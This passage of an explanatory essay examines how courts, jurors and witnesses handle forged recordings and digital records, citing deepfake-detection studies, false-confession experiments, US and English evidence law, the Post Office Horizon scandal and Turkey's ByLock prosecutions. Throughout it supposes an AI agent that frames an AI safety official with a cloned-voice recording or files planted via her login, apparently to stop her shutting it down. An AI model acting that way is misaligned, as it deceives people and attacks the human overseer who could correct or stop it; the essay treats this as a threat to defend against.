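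English criminal courts have long expected some account of where a recording came from. In *R v Robson* (1972), the defence disputed tapes that journalists from The Times had secretly made of London detectives suspected of corruption. The judge held that the prosecution had to make a *prima facie* case that the tapes were original, meaning a case good enough to stand unless someone rebuts it. This required evidence of the tapes' history up to the moment they reached the court. He admitted them. English judges can also exclude prosecution evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair.

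A colleague's recognition of the official's voice would not by itself supply that history. If the recording had come from an anonymous account, the prosecution would have to explain the gap, and the official's lawyer could point to it without first producing evidence that AI was used. The official might therefore be better off than under Rule 901(a), though this is uncertain because a *prima facie* case is not a demanding standard and *Robson* is much older than voice cloning.

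In English civil cases, a party who receives a document from the other side is treated as admitting that it is authentic unless she serves a notice requiring the other side to prove it at trial. The rule also covers recordings. She doesn't have to show that the item is fake before serving the notice, so her first step is much easier than it would be under the American draft. But she must normally serve it by the last date for serving witness statements, or within seven days of receiving the document if that is later. If she misses the deadline, she may have accepted a forgery as genuine without ever examining it.

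## Do fakes persuade jurors, witnesses and the accused?

Once a judge admits the recording, the jurors must decide whether to believe it. By then it may also have changed what witnesses say, and perhaps what the official believes about herself. Psychologists have studied how fakes affect jurors, witnesses and the accused, though mostly with students and paid online volunteers and seldom in anything resembling a trial.

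### How often people can tell

People are only slightly better than chance at telling real media from fake. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent, where guessing would score 50. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 48.9 to 62.1 percent, so participants may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was 62 percent for audio, 57 percent for video, 53 percent for images and 52 percent for text, all with wide margins of error. A separate calculation in the paper, based on odds ratios, gave only 39 percent, so the result depends a good deal on the method used to combine the studies.

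A newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still pictures of faces. It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found that people told real faces from fake ones with 56.1 percent accuracy. That is statistically better than chance, but too low to give a defendant much protection.

The official's case depends on a voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people, each from two short recordings. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener answered "same" 83 percent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with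 similar voices, the median was 11 percent, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to every pair.

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or made by AI. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, and did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. The clips averaged about five seconds, so a ten-minute fake of the official might be easier to expose, but a forger can keep the recording short. The listeners didn't know the speakers. A colleague of the official might notice an odd turn of phrase, but the study didn't measure how much this would help.

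*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, the largest recent study of voices, suggests that people are becoming more suspicious without getting better at telling real speech from fake. It compared 1,768 listeners in 2026 with 472 in 2021. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the later group heard fakes from many more systems. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and listeners caught 61.3 percent of them.

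Results for the newest video are similar. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of 17,850 clips. Their judgements were right 60.3 percent of the time for generated clips and 71.9 percent for real ones, and they called real footage generated 22.8 percent of the time. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, so chance accuracy isn't exactly 50 percent. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people were shown 36 clips, half of them real, and were right 60 percent of the time.

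Training helps people detect fakes a little in some studies and not at all in others. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65 percent when researchers gave people feedback, help from AI or versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws. But in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain activity without making them better at telling fake speech from real speech. A court could not expect much from giving jurors a ten-minute lesson on spotting deepfakes.

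### What a warning does

Jurors would normally know that a recording is disputed, so it matters how people respond when told a video may be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the second, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others a deepfake with a different actor's face. Before watching, they received either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake.

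The table gives the share of participants who judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General reminder | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific warning | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a control group, which saw a version with noise covering the admission, the share was 10.4 percent. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence, but nearly half the people who received it still relied on the video. Some of them did so even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

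The general reminder is closer to what jurors already know from the news. It did not make people more likely to recognise the deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt, including when the video was real. In the table, the reminder reduced reliance on the deepfake more than reliance on the real video, which might mean it helped people tell them apart. But each group had only about 40 people, and the reminder's effect on guilt ratings did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two videos.

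The specific warning also made people more inclined to think the real video was a deepfake, so to some extent they believed the warning whether or not it was true. That would help the official if an honest expert testified that her recording was fake, but it would also help a guilty defendant who found an expert willing to say the same about a real one.

The experiments may exaggerate how stubborn people are. Carter doesn't exist, and a participant might reasonably have assumed he was guilty in the story whether or not the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Jurors in a real trial would also hear evidence about how someone made the fake, instead of reading one line on a screen.

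A deepfake can show an accuser instead of the accused. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) had British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched an AI-generated woman tell a podcast that she had seen a local politician driving the car. They ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. In both, a warning that the video was probably fake lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings remained well above those of people who had never seen the video.

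In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even the bad reputation and the warning together removed only about half of the effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using a discredited accusation when nothing replaces it, because without it they have no explanation of who was driving. If they are right, the official's lawyer should not only prove that the recording is fake but also offer the jury an account of who or what made it and why, which is harder when the culprit is an unidentified AI agent.

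### Whether jurors do better together

Suppose each of twelve jurors has a 60 percent chance of judging a recording correctly, and they vote before talking to each other. If their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 67 percent of the time, wrong 16 percent of the time and tied otherwise. But all twelve hear the same recording, and a very good clone would fool most of them, so their errors would be correlated. Discussion would help mainly if one juror noticed something the others could check.

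The best evidence on deliberation comes from a mock trial that researchers at Swansea University held in September 2023. The prosecution relied on a real Twitter video of an airstrike in Yemen. According to the university's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors' trust*, the defence argued that nobody knew for certain who had filmed it, so nobody could question that person in court.

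Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that the mock jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert who had analysed it. They spent little time discussing deepfakes. They hesitated to rely on the video because its maker was not there to testify, which would help the official if her recording had come from an anonymous account. But the video was genuine, so the exercise couldn't show whether discussion exposes a fake. No published experiment appears to have had a jury deliberate over a deepfake.

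### Innocent people who confessed

*Innocent But Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2008) tested whether a doctored video could persuade people that they themselves had done something wrong. The researchers filmed 30 University of Warwick students playing a quiz game with fake money. A green tick on the monitor told players to take money from the bank after a correct answer, and a red cross told them to pay money back after a wrong one. Before the students returned later that day, the researchers edited some of the films, replacing a green tick with a red cross so that the player seemed to take money after a wrong answer.

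An experimenter then accused each student of taking the money. Half saw the doctored clip and half were only told that a video existed. The experimenter asked them to sign a confession, which would cost them their £6 fee. All 30 signed. All 15 who had seen the clip signed at the first request, compared with 11 of the 15 who had only heard about it.

Some students might have signed only to avoid an argument. To find out what they believed, the researchers had an assistant pose as another participant in the waiting room, ask what had happened and secretly record the conversation. Ten of the 15 who had seen the clip spoke as though they were certain they had taken the money, but so did nine of those who had only heard about it.

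The video mattered more when the accusation was less plausible. In a second experiment with 30 new students, the experimenter accused each of having taken money three times, and 28 signed. Of the 15 who saw the clips, 11 fully believed they had done it, compared with 2 of the 15 who had only heard about them. Five of those who saw the clips, and nobody in the other group, also explained or guessed how it had happened. One student told the assistant that they didn't remember taking the money, "but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear".

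The groups were small. A larger problem, which Nash and Wade acknowledge, is that they mentioned a video to every student they accused, so they can't say how many would have confessed anyway. The supposed offence could also have been an honest slip in a confusing game.

The official is therefore unlikely to come to believe that she offered secrets to a competitor, since people remember a conversation like that. Planted files are more like the quiz. If a detective showed her a log indicating that she had copied a confidential folder to her laptop in March, she might assume she had done it by accident and say so, which would give the prosecutor an admission that she copied the files.

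### Witnesses who had seen nothing

Wade and two colleagues used a similar game to test witnesses, as described in the University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*. Each of 60 participants sat beside a member of the research team, whom they took for another player. The researchers later doctored the film to make this person appear to cheat the bank. They asked the participants to sign a statement only if they had seen the cheating themselves, and said the statement could be used in disciplinary action.

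Nearly 40 percent of those who watched the doctored film signed at once, and another 10 percent signed when asked again. About 10 percent signed after hearing only that a film existed, and about 5 percent after hearing only that the other player was suspected. Each group had 20 people, so there were roughly ten false witnesses among those who watched the film, two among those who only heard of it, and one among those told only of the suspicion.

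The university's description of the signers as believing the film over what they had seen may be too strong. They had been busy with their own screens, so many probably had no clear memory of their neighbour's behaviour. Some may have signed because they were sure the cheating had happened, without believing they remembered it. A court would receive the same signed statement in either case.

Both Warwick experiments predate modern deepfakes and used simple editing. The nearest known test with AI-made video is Murphy and Flynn's *Deepfake false memories*, which concerned news stories rather than the participants' own experiences. According to 1Cademy's *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results* (2021), adding an image or a deepfake to the text of a fake story about the film *The Shining* produced more false memories, but doing the same with a fake story about Barack Obama did not.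 More realistic video therefore doesn't automatically make a false memory more likely.

### Testimony that came from the fake

A single forged recording can give investigators what looks like a second piece of evidence. Suppose the official's deputy hears it and then honestly recalls that she seemed secretive after a call that week. He may pass any test of sincerity, but he would probably have forgotten the call if he had never heard the recording.

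A juror can count the recording twice if it is also the source of the deputy's memory. Suppose the juror starts with a 20 percent suspicion of guilt, or odds of one to four, and thinks the recording is four times as likely to exist if the official is guilty. The odds are now even. If the juror then treats the deputy's memory as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to four to one, or 80 percent. If the memory came entirely from the recording, the figure should stay at 50 percent. Detectives can reduce the risk by asking witnesses what they remember, and writing it down, before playing them anything.

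A confession is especially damaging to the accused because jurors trust it so much. The Association for Psychological Science describes research in which people watching a trial rated the confession as the most incriminating evidence. Other studies found that conviction rates rose even when jurors thought the confession was coerced and said it had not influenced them. In a review of research on false confessions, Kassin et al. (2025) add that a confession can corrupt other evidence and make innocent people more likely to plead guilty.

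False confessions can also contain details that only the culprit should know. Garrett (2010), in *Substance of False Confessions*, studied people who had confessed and whom the courts later exonerated. All but two had given surprisingly rich and accurate accounts, and he concludes that the details must have come from someone else, most likely the police during questioning. A fake could also supply such details. If the official had watched a forged video before her interview, she could describe the room and the other person's coat, and a jury might take this as proof that she had been there. Kassin et al. want police to record every interrogation from beginning to end. If the recording included police showing her the video, her lawyer could use it to show that she learned those details there.

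### When the police use false evidence themselves

American police are allowed to lie to suspects to some extent. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court accepted a man's confession even though police had falsely told him that his cousin had already confessed. Nash and Wade write that American interrogators are also allowed to fabricate physical evidence. Some state courts, however, have been stricter.

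In *State v. Cayward* (1989), police in Florida suspected a 19-year-old of sexually assaulting and killing his five-year-old niece. They typed two false laboratory reports that linked him to semen on her underwear, and he confessed after seeing them. A Florida appeal court excluded the confession. It distinguished forged documents from spoken lies, partly because a convincing report could remain in a file and later pass for genuine in court. A New Jersey appeal court took a similar view in *State v. Patton* (2003), where an officer had posed as an eyewitness in a fabricated audio recording. By contrast, Nevada's highest court had accepted statements that police obtained with a false laboratory report in *Sheriff v. Bessey* (1996). Since 2021, Illinois and several other states have restricted the use of deception when police question minors.

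These limits apply only to officers who know they are deceiving the suspect, so they wouldn't help someone framed by an AI agent. In *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a confession is involuntary under the Constitution only if the police acted coercively. A detective who plays the official a forged recording, believing it to be genuine, isn't knowingly deceiving her. If she then confessed, the judge would probably admit the confession unless the detective had also pressured her improperly.

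### How far a courtroom differs

The students at Warwick stood to lose £6, which probably raised the number who signed, since few people would accept a prison sentence as readily. The low stakes cast less doubt on the finding that many came to believe the accusation, because the students had nothing to gain by telling a stranger in a waiting room that they were guilty. Real suspects also face pressures that no ethics committee would allow in an experiment, including hours of questioning and the fear of a longer sentence if they don't cooperate.

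Cross-examination offers more protection to the official. A lawyer could ask the deputy when he first remembered the call, whom he told before he heard the recording, and whether he wrote anything down. The signers in the Warwick experiment didn't have to answer such questions, and some might have withdrawn their statements if they had. Cross-examination works less well on a witness who has come to believe his own statement, and it doesn't happen if the official pleads guilty.

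Growing suspicion of recordings should make jurors slower to convict on a recording alone. But the listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* had become worse at recognising genuine speech. That kind of doubt could hurt the official if her best defence is a genuine video of the presentation she was giving at the time of the supposed call.

Suspicion alone can also lead to a false accusation. In a Pennsylvania case that Jenkins and colleagues mention, police wrongly accused Raffaella Spone of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates. One video appeared to show a girl vaping, and forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated it. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

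## Can an innocent defendant undo the damage in time?

The evidence that clears an innocent person may already exist on the day of the arrest. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail while her bank held the records that placed her in another state, and Melissa Sims waited eight months for prosecutors to drop a charge that phone records contradicted. Someone has to look for such records, have the power to demand them and pay for any expert help. The police have most of the power and money, but they have little reason to keep looking once they think they have the right person.

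### Bail

When American police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge must normally confirm within 48 hours that they had probable cause (*County of Riverside v. McLaughlin*, 1991). The judge can rely on an officer's written statement. The bail hearing is mainly about whether the defendant might flee or endanger somebody. In federal court, the defendant can testify and question witnesses at this hearing, but nobody has to authenticate a recording, as is also true of a warrant application. Few defendants could produce an expert's report within days of their arrest.

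Many defendants stay in jail before trial. Prison Policy Initiative's *Mass Incarceration* (2026) counts 465,000 people in pretrial detention in the United States, 426,000 of them in local jails. Only about 120,000 people in local jails have been convicted. Since 1997, all the net growth in the jail population has come from people awaiting trial.

The safety official would probably get bail because she has a home, a career and no criminal record. But the judge might order her to stay away from the company, its staff and its computers, which is a reasonable condition for someone accused of stealing files. That order would stop her from shutting down the AI agent as effectively as jail would. It would also cut her off from her work calendar and email, which might show where she was when the supposed conversation took place.

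### The plea offer

In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court said that guilty pleas account for 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state ones. The US Sentencing Commission's recent federal figures are still about 97 percent. The state figure is less certain because it comes from older surveys.

Evidence rules do little for a defendant who pleads guilty. A federal judge must check that the plea is voluntary and has a factual basis, but the prosecutor can supply that basis by summarising the evidence. Nobody has to authenticate a recording or produce the source device, and draft Rule 901(c) wouldn't change this. The rules still have some indirect effect, because a prosecutor who expects a judge to exclude the recording may offer better terms or drop the case. But the defence has to find the recording's weakness before the offer expires.

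An innocent person can have good reasons to accept a plea deal. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a Kentucky prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years for passing a forged cheque for $88.30, and threatened to seek a life sentence under a repeat-offender law if he refused. Hayes went to trial and got life, and the Supreme Court upheld the prosecutor's tactic. Suppose the official could accept probation now or risk five years in prison at trial, and her lawyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the jury will believe the recording. Her expected sentence at trial would be a year and a half in prison. She might well take probation, although the conviction would probably end her career in AI safety.

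People in jail are under even more pressure to plead guilty, especially if a plea means they can go home. The economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who had by chance come before more lenient or stricter bail judges. They estimated that release before trial lowered the probability of a conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty. The study can't show how many of the extra guilty pleas among detained defendants came from innocent people.

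### Who holds the evidence

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could realistically change the result. The duty extends to evidence that only the police know about (*Kyles v. Whitley*, 1995). But in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that before a guilty plea, prosecutors need not disclose material that only undermines their witnesses. Lower courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose stronger evidence of innocence at that stage.

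The official's larger problem is that prosecutors can disclose only what the government has. If the company never gave the police its AI agent's activity logs, prosecutors have no logs to disclose. Her lawyer could ask the court for a subpoena, but under *United States v. Nixon* (1974) he would have to say fairly precisely what he is looking for and why it matters. That is difficult when all she knows is that she never said the words on the recording.

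Federal privacy law also generally stops email providers from giving a defendant the contents of someone else's messages, while police can get them with a warrant. A provider may release login records, which could be more useful for tracing the anonymous account. If the police lose something that might have helped her, she must usually show bad faith before a court will find that they violated her constitutional rights (*Arizona v. Youngblood*, 1988).

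Police in England and Wales must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. If the official asked them to check the agent's logs, this duty would give her a stronger argument than she would have in the United States. But officers may have to search a vast amount of material. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the average fraud case contains over 4 million documents. In July 2026 the government accepted proposals to let police use AI to review them.

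AI could find evidence that an exhausted officer would miss. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns, however, that some of the most serious disclosure failures of recent years happened because people had the material but did not recognise its significance. A search for words such as "fraud" and "fake" may miss an ordinary email that helps the defence. In the official's case, the important document might be a request to move a meeting, which would seem important only to someone who knows when the call supposedly took place.

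### Paying for an expert

Glen Ake, charged with two murders in Oklahoma, could not afford a psychiatrist to support an insanity defence. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the state must give a poor defendant access to a competent psychiatrist if sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. Many courts have since applied the principle to other kinds of expert, but the Supreme Court has never settled how far it goes.

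A defendant has to explain why they need an expert. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court upheld a refusal to pay for fingerprint and ballistics experts because the defendant had offered "little more than undeveloped assertions" that they would help. The official would therefore have to point to specific signs of forgery, as she would under draft Rule 901(c), and explain what an examiner could test.

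Even a defendant who is entitled to an expert may get a bad one. Anthony Ray Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that Alabama would pay no more than $1,000 for a firearms expert, and hired one he knew was inadequate. Hinton was convicted of two murders. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the lawyer's mistake about the funding fell below the constitutional standard for legal representation. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year, after Hinton had spent nearly 30 years on death row.

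Digital forensics is expensive too. Private examiners in the United States commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour, though fees vary too much for a reliable average. At $350 an hour, 40 hours of work would cost $14,000, before any testimony. The official would get no help under *Ake* if the court decided she could pay this herself, even though she may have lost her salary when the company suspended her. Public money for the year can also run out, as it did in July 2025, when the federal courts suspended payments to court-appointed private lawyers and the experts who worked with them.

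The examination may take only days, but the defence first has to get the device or a full copy of its contents. The examiner may also have a backlog, and the prosecution may want its own expert to respond. Federal law normally requires a trial to start within 70 days of the indictment or first court appearance, but a judge can exclude time the defence needs to prepare from that limit. The defendant may therefore have to choose between an early trial without an expert and a later one with a proper examination.

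### When the prosecutor is deceived too

Tom Mooney, a labour activist, went to prison for a bombing that killed ten people in San Francisco in 1916. He said prosecutors had knowingly used perjured testimony against him. In *Mooney v. Holohan* (1935), the Supreme Court said that a conviction obtained through such deliberate deception violates due process, but it told him to return to the state courts first. California's governor pardoned him in 1939, after more than 22 years in custody.

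*Napue v. Illinois* (1959) extended the rule to prosecutors who hear their own witness lie and don't correct it. The main witness in that case told the jury that nobody had promised him anything for testifying, and the prosecutor knew this was untrue. In February 2025 the Supreme Court applied the rule when it ordered a new trial for Richard Glossip, whom Oklahoma had tried to execute several times. Prosecutors in his case had knowingly let their main witness testify falsely.

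These cases all concern what the prosecutor knew. If the prosecutor believed the forged recording was real, most federal appeals courts would find no violation of the rule. One exception is *Sanders v. Sullivan* (1988), in which the federal appeals court in New York held that due process can also forbid a state from leaving a conviction in place after a credible recantation shows that it depended on perjury. It isn't clear how a court would apply this reasoning to a forged recording, because the software that made it can't take back testimony as a witness can.

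Before trial, the official's lawyer could send the prosecutor any forensic report that suggests the recording is forged. An honest prosecutor might then investigate or drop the case. If the prosecutor went ahead, she would find it harder to claim later that she had no warning. But a disputed expert report doesn't prove that she knew the recording was false, particularly if her own expert disagreed.

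### After a conviction

An appeal court normally reviews what happened at the trial and doesn't hear new evidence. If an examiner exposes the forgery after the verdict, the official would need to ask for a new trial, usually within three years in federal court. She must show that she could not have found the evidence earlier with reasonable diligence, and that it would probably lead to an acquittal. A judge might decide that she should have hired the examiner before the trial. If she pleaded guilty, she may have given up most of her right to appeal. States have no constitutional duty to provide a lawyer for later challenges (*Pennsylvania v. Finley*, 1987).

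Correcting even a simple mistake can take years. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti describes a case in Manchester where prosecutors used a nine-second video as evidence that a teenager belonged to a gang. He had an unconditional offer to study law but served three years before the Court of Appeal found that he had been misidentified in the video and quashed his conviction.

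Compensation depends heavily on how the case ended. Under federal law, a wrongly convicted person can receive up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or $100,000 for each year on death row, and most states have their own compensation laws. These laws generally exclude people who were jailed before trial but never convicted, such as Lipps. Germany, by contrast, also compensates people who were detained before trial and later acquitted.

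Suing the authorities is difficult. Prosecutors have complete immunity for their decisions when they bring and present a case (*Imbler v. Pachtman*, 1976), and police officers who reasonably believed a forgery usually have a good defence. A defendant can sue officials who fabricated evidence, but that doesn't help if an AI agent fabricated it. The defendant might instead sue the company that ran the agent, or its developer. No court is known to have decided such a claim, and the defendant would need the same logs and experts to prove it.

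### The Post Office scandal

The largest test of how courts handle wrong computer records took place in Britain, though nobody had forged those records to frame anyone. From 1999 the Post Office required subpostmasters, who run local branches, to use Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu. It sometimes showed that money was missing when none was. Many subpostmasters covered the supposed shortfalls from their savings, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. Others were charged with theft or false accounting.

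Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports over 700 convictions, while Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) refers to over 900 wrongful prosecutions. The figures may differ partly because the Post Office brought most of the cases and other bodies brought the rest. The government's benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and its review of those cases was behind schedule in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

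The Post Office could prosecute because anyone in England and Wales, including a company, may bring a private prosecution. It was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. An English employer that believed the recording of the safety official could also prosecute without first persuading the police.

The Post Office did not tell defendants about faults it knew of. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She had an expert witness, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's problems, but the court let the trial go ahead. The jury convicted her, partly on evidence from a Fujitsu engineer, and she was pregnant when she went to prison. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about and was not a reliable witness. People he had helped to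 convict did not learn of that advice until 2020.

Other subpostmasters never had a trial. Jo Hamilton feared going to prison, so she pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2008 after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury examined the computer records.

It also emerged that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The safety official would have a similar problem if an AI agent had used her login, because only the company could reveal that it had.

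Computer Weekly first reported on seven affected subpostmasters in 2009. A group of 555 then sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained serious faults. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's and Hamilton's. An act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024, by which time some people had lived with a conviction for more than 20 years.

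Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. LBC reports that by July 2026 the government had funded about £1.5 billion in payments to victims but warned that some claims might not be settled that year. Fujitsu had still paid the victims nothing directly.

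The Post Office is also opposing appeals by people convicted over Capture, a program that branches used before Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026). Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that one of those convicted had already died and that her elderly husband faced another wait (Parallel Parliament).

The official would probably be alone, whereas hundreds of subpostmasters with similar stories could eventually share the cost of a lawsuit and show that the same system had failed them all.

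### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly and that nobody had used it improperly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded in 1997 that the section served "no useful purpose", and Parliament repealed it.

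Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, points out that courts could not function without presumptions, which keep most cases manageable. A prosecutor should not have to call an engineer to explain every text message. The presumption that a computer record is reliable is, in principle, easy to challenge. According to Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the defence needs only a little evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the record is reliable.

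However, a defendant may have no way to get that evidence. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says it is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system, and the academics at PROBabLE Futures (2025) call the burden unmanageable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Both explanations are probably right, since even if the presumption is easy to rebut in theory, a defendant will struggle to rebut it when the other side hides the system's faults.

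Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. The next month she proposed a narrower amendment that would have admitted computer evidence if it was unchallenged, if it could not reasonably be challenged, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both proposals. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who supported her, said he had the impression that the minister intended to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules.

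The *1 May 2026 agenda* of the committee that writes those rules included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, but the presumption was not on the June agenda. The committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, note that the rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so new rules might help defendants challenge computer evidence while leaving the presumption in place. In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) was still listed as a closed call for evidence, with no outcome. Keir Starmer's government, which began the review, had left office by then. No change to the presumption is known.

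Other countries are stricter. Arbuthnot told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. But the Bhima Koregaon defendants spent years in Indian jails before any trial at which that process could help them.

Repealing the presumption would only sometimes help the official. If an agent planted files through her login, the computer would have worked properly and accurately recorded that her account saved them. The old section 69 might have served her better than a test of reliability alone, because it also covered improper use. But a signed certificate from someone responsible for the computer often satisfied it, and an employer who had been fooled could have signed one honestly.

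### Courts under political control

All these safeguards depend on someone in authority being willing to look at evidence of innocence. Where officials want a conviction and can pressure judges, even a poor forgery may be enough. An AI agent trying to remove a critic of such a government would only need to give the prosecutor a forgery he could use, even if the prosecutor knew it was fake.

Turkey's prosecutions after the failed coup of July 2016 often relied on disputed digital evidence. The government blamed the coup on Fethullah Gülen's followers, and prosecutors charged tens of thousands of people with belonging to his movement, often because their phones had apparently connected to ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The intelligence agency had obtained data from the app's server and supplied lists of users.

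In December 2017 the chief prosecutor's office in Ankara announced that 11,480 phone numbers had been wrongly linked to ByLock. Hidden code in other apps, including a music player and Muslim prayer-time apps, had connected those phones to ByLock's server without their owners' knowledge. Prosecutors alleged that Gülen's followers had arranged this to hide the real users among innocent people. If so, they created false digital traces for thousands of people to confuse investigators, not to get any particular person punished. Some of those people had already lost their jobs or gone to prison.

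The authorities corrected this mistake after lawyers and independent examiners pointed it out. But the correction also suited the government, which could blame Gülen's movement for the false traces, as it had in the Sledgehammer case.

Defendants who questioned the rest of the ByLock data had less success. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, received a sentence of more than six years, mainly for using the app. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Turkish courts had treated use of ByLock as almost automatic proof of guilt. They had also not given him the raw data or properly explained why he couldn't have it. Around 8,500 similar complaints were then pending before the European court. A Turkish court convicted him again at his retrial in 2024.

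A defendant needs an independent judge to order a drive released for examination, fund a defence expert, grant bail or throw out a forged item. The right to appeal does little good if the higher court answers to the same officials. Disclosure rules also depend on judges, because a prosecutor can safely hide evidence unless a court will punish him for it.

Some protections don't need the court's cooperation. A defendant's family may keep backups abroad, a foreign laboratory can examine a copy of the drive, and journalists can publish the findings. Those findings may restore a prisoner's reputation, and foreign governments may press for his release, but neither the laboratory nor the journalists can order it.
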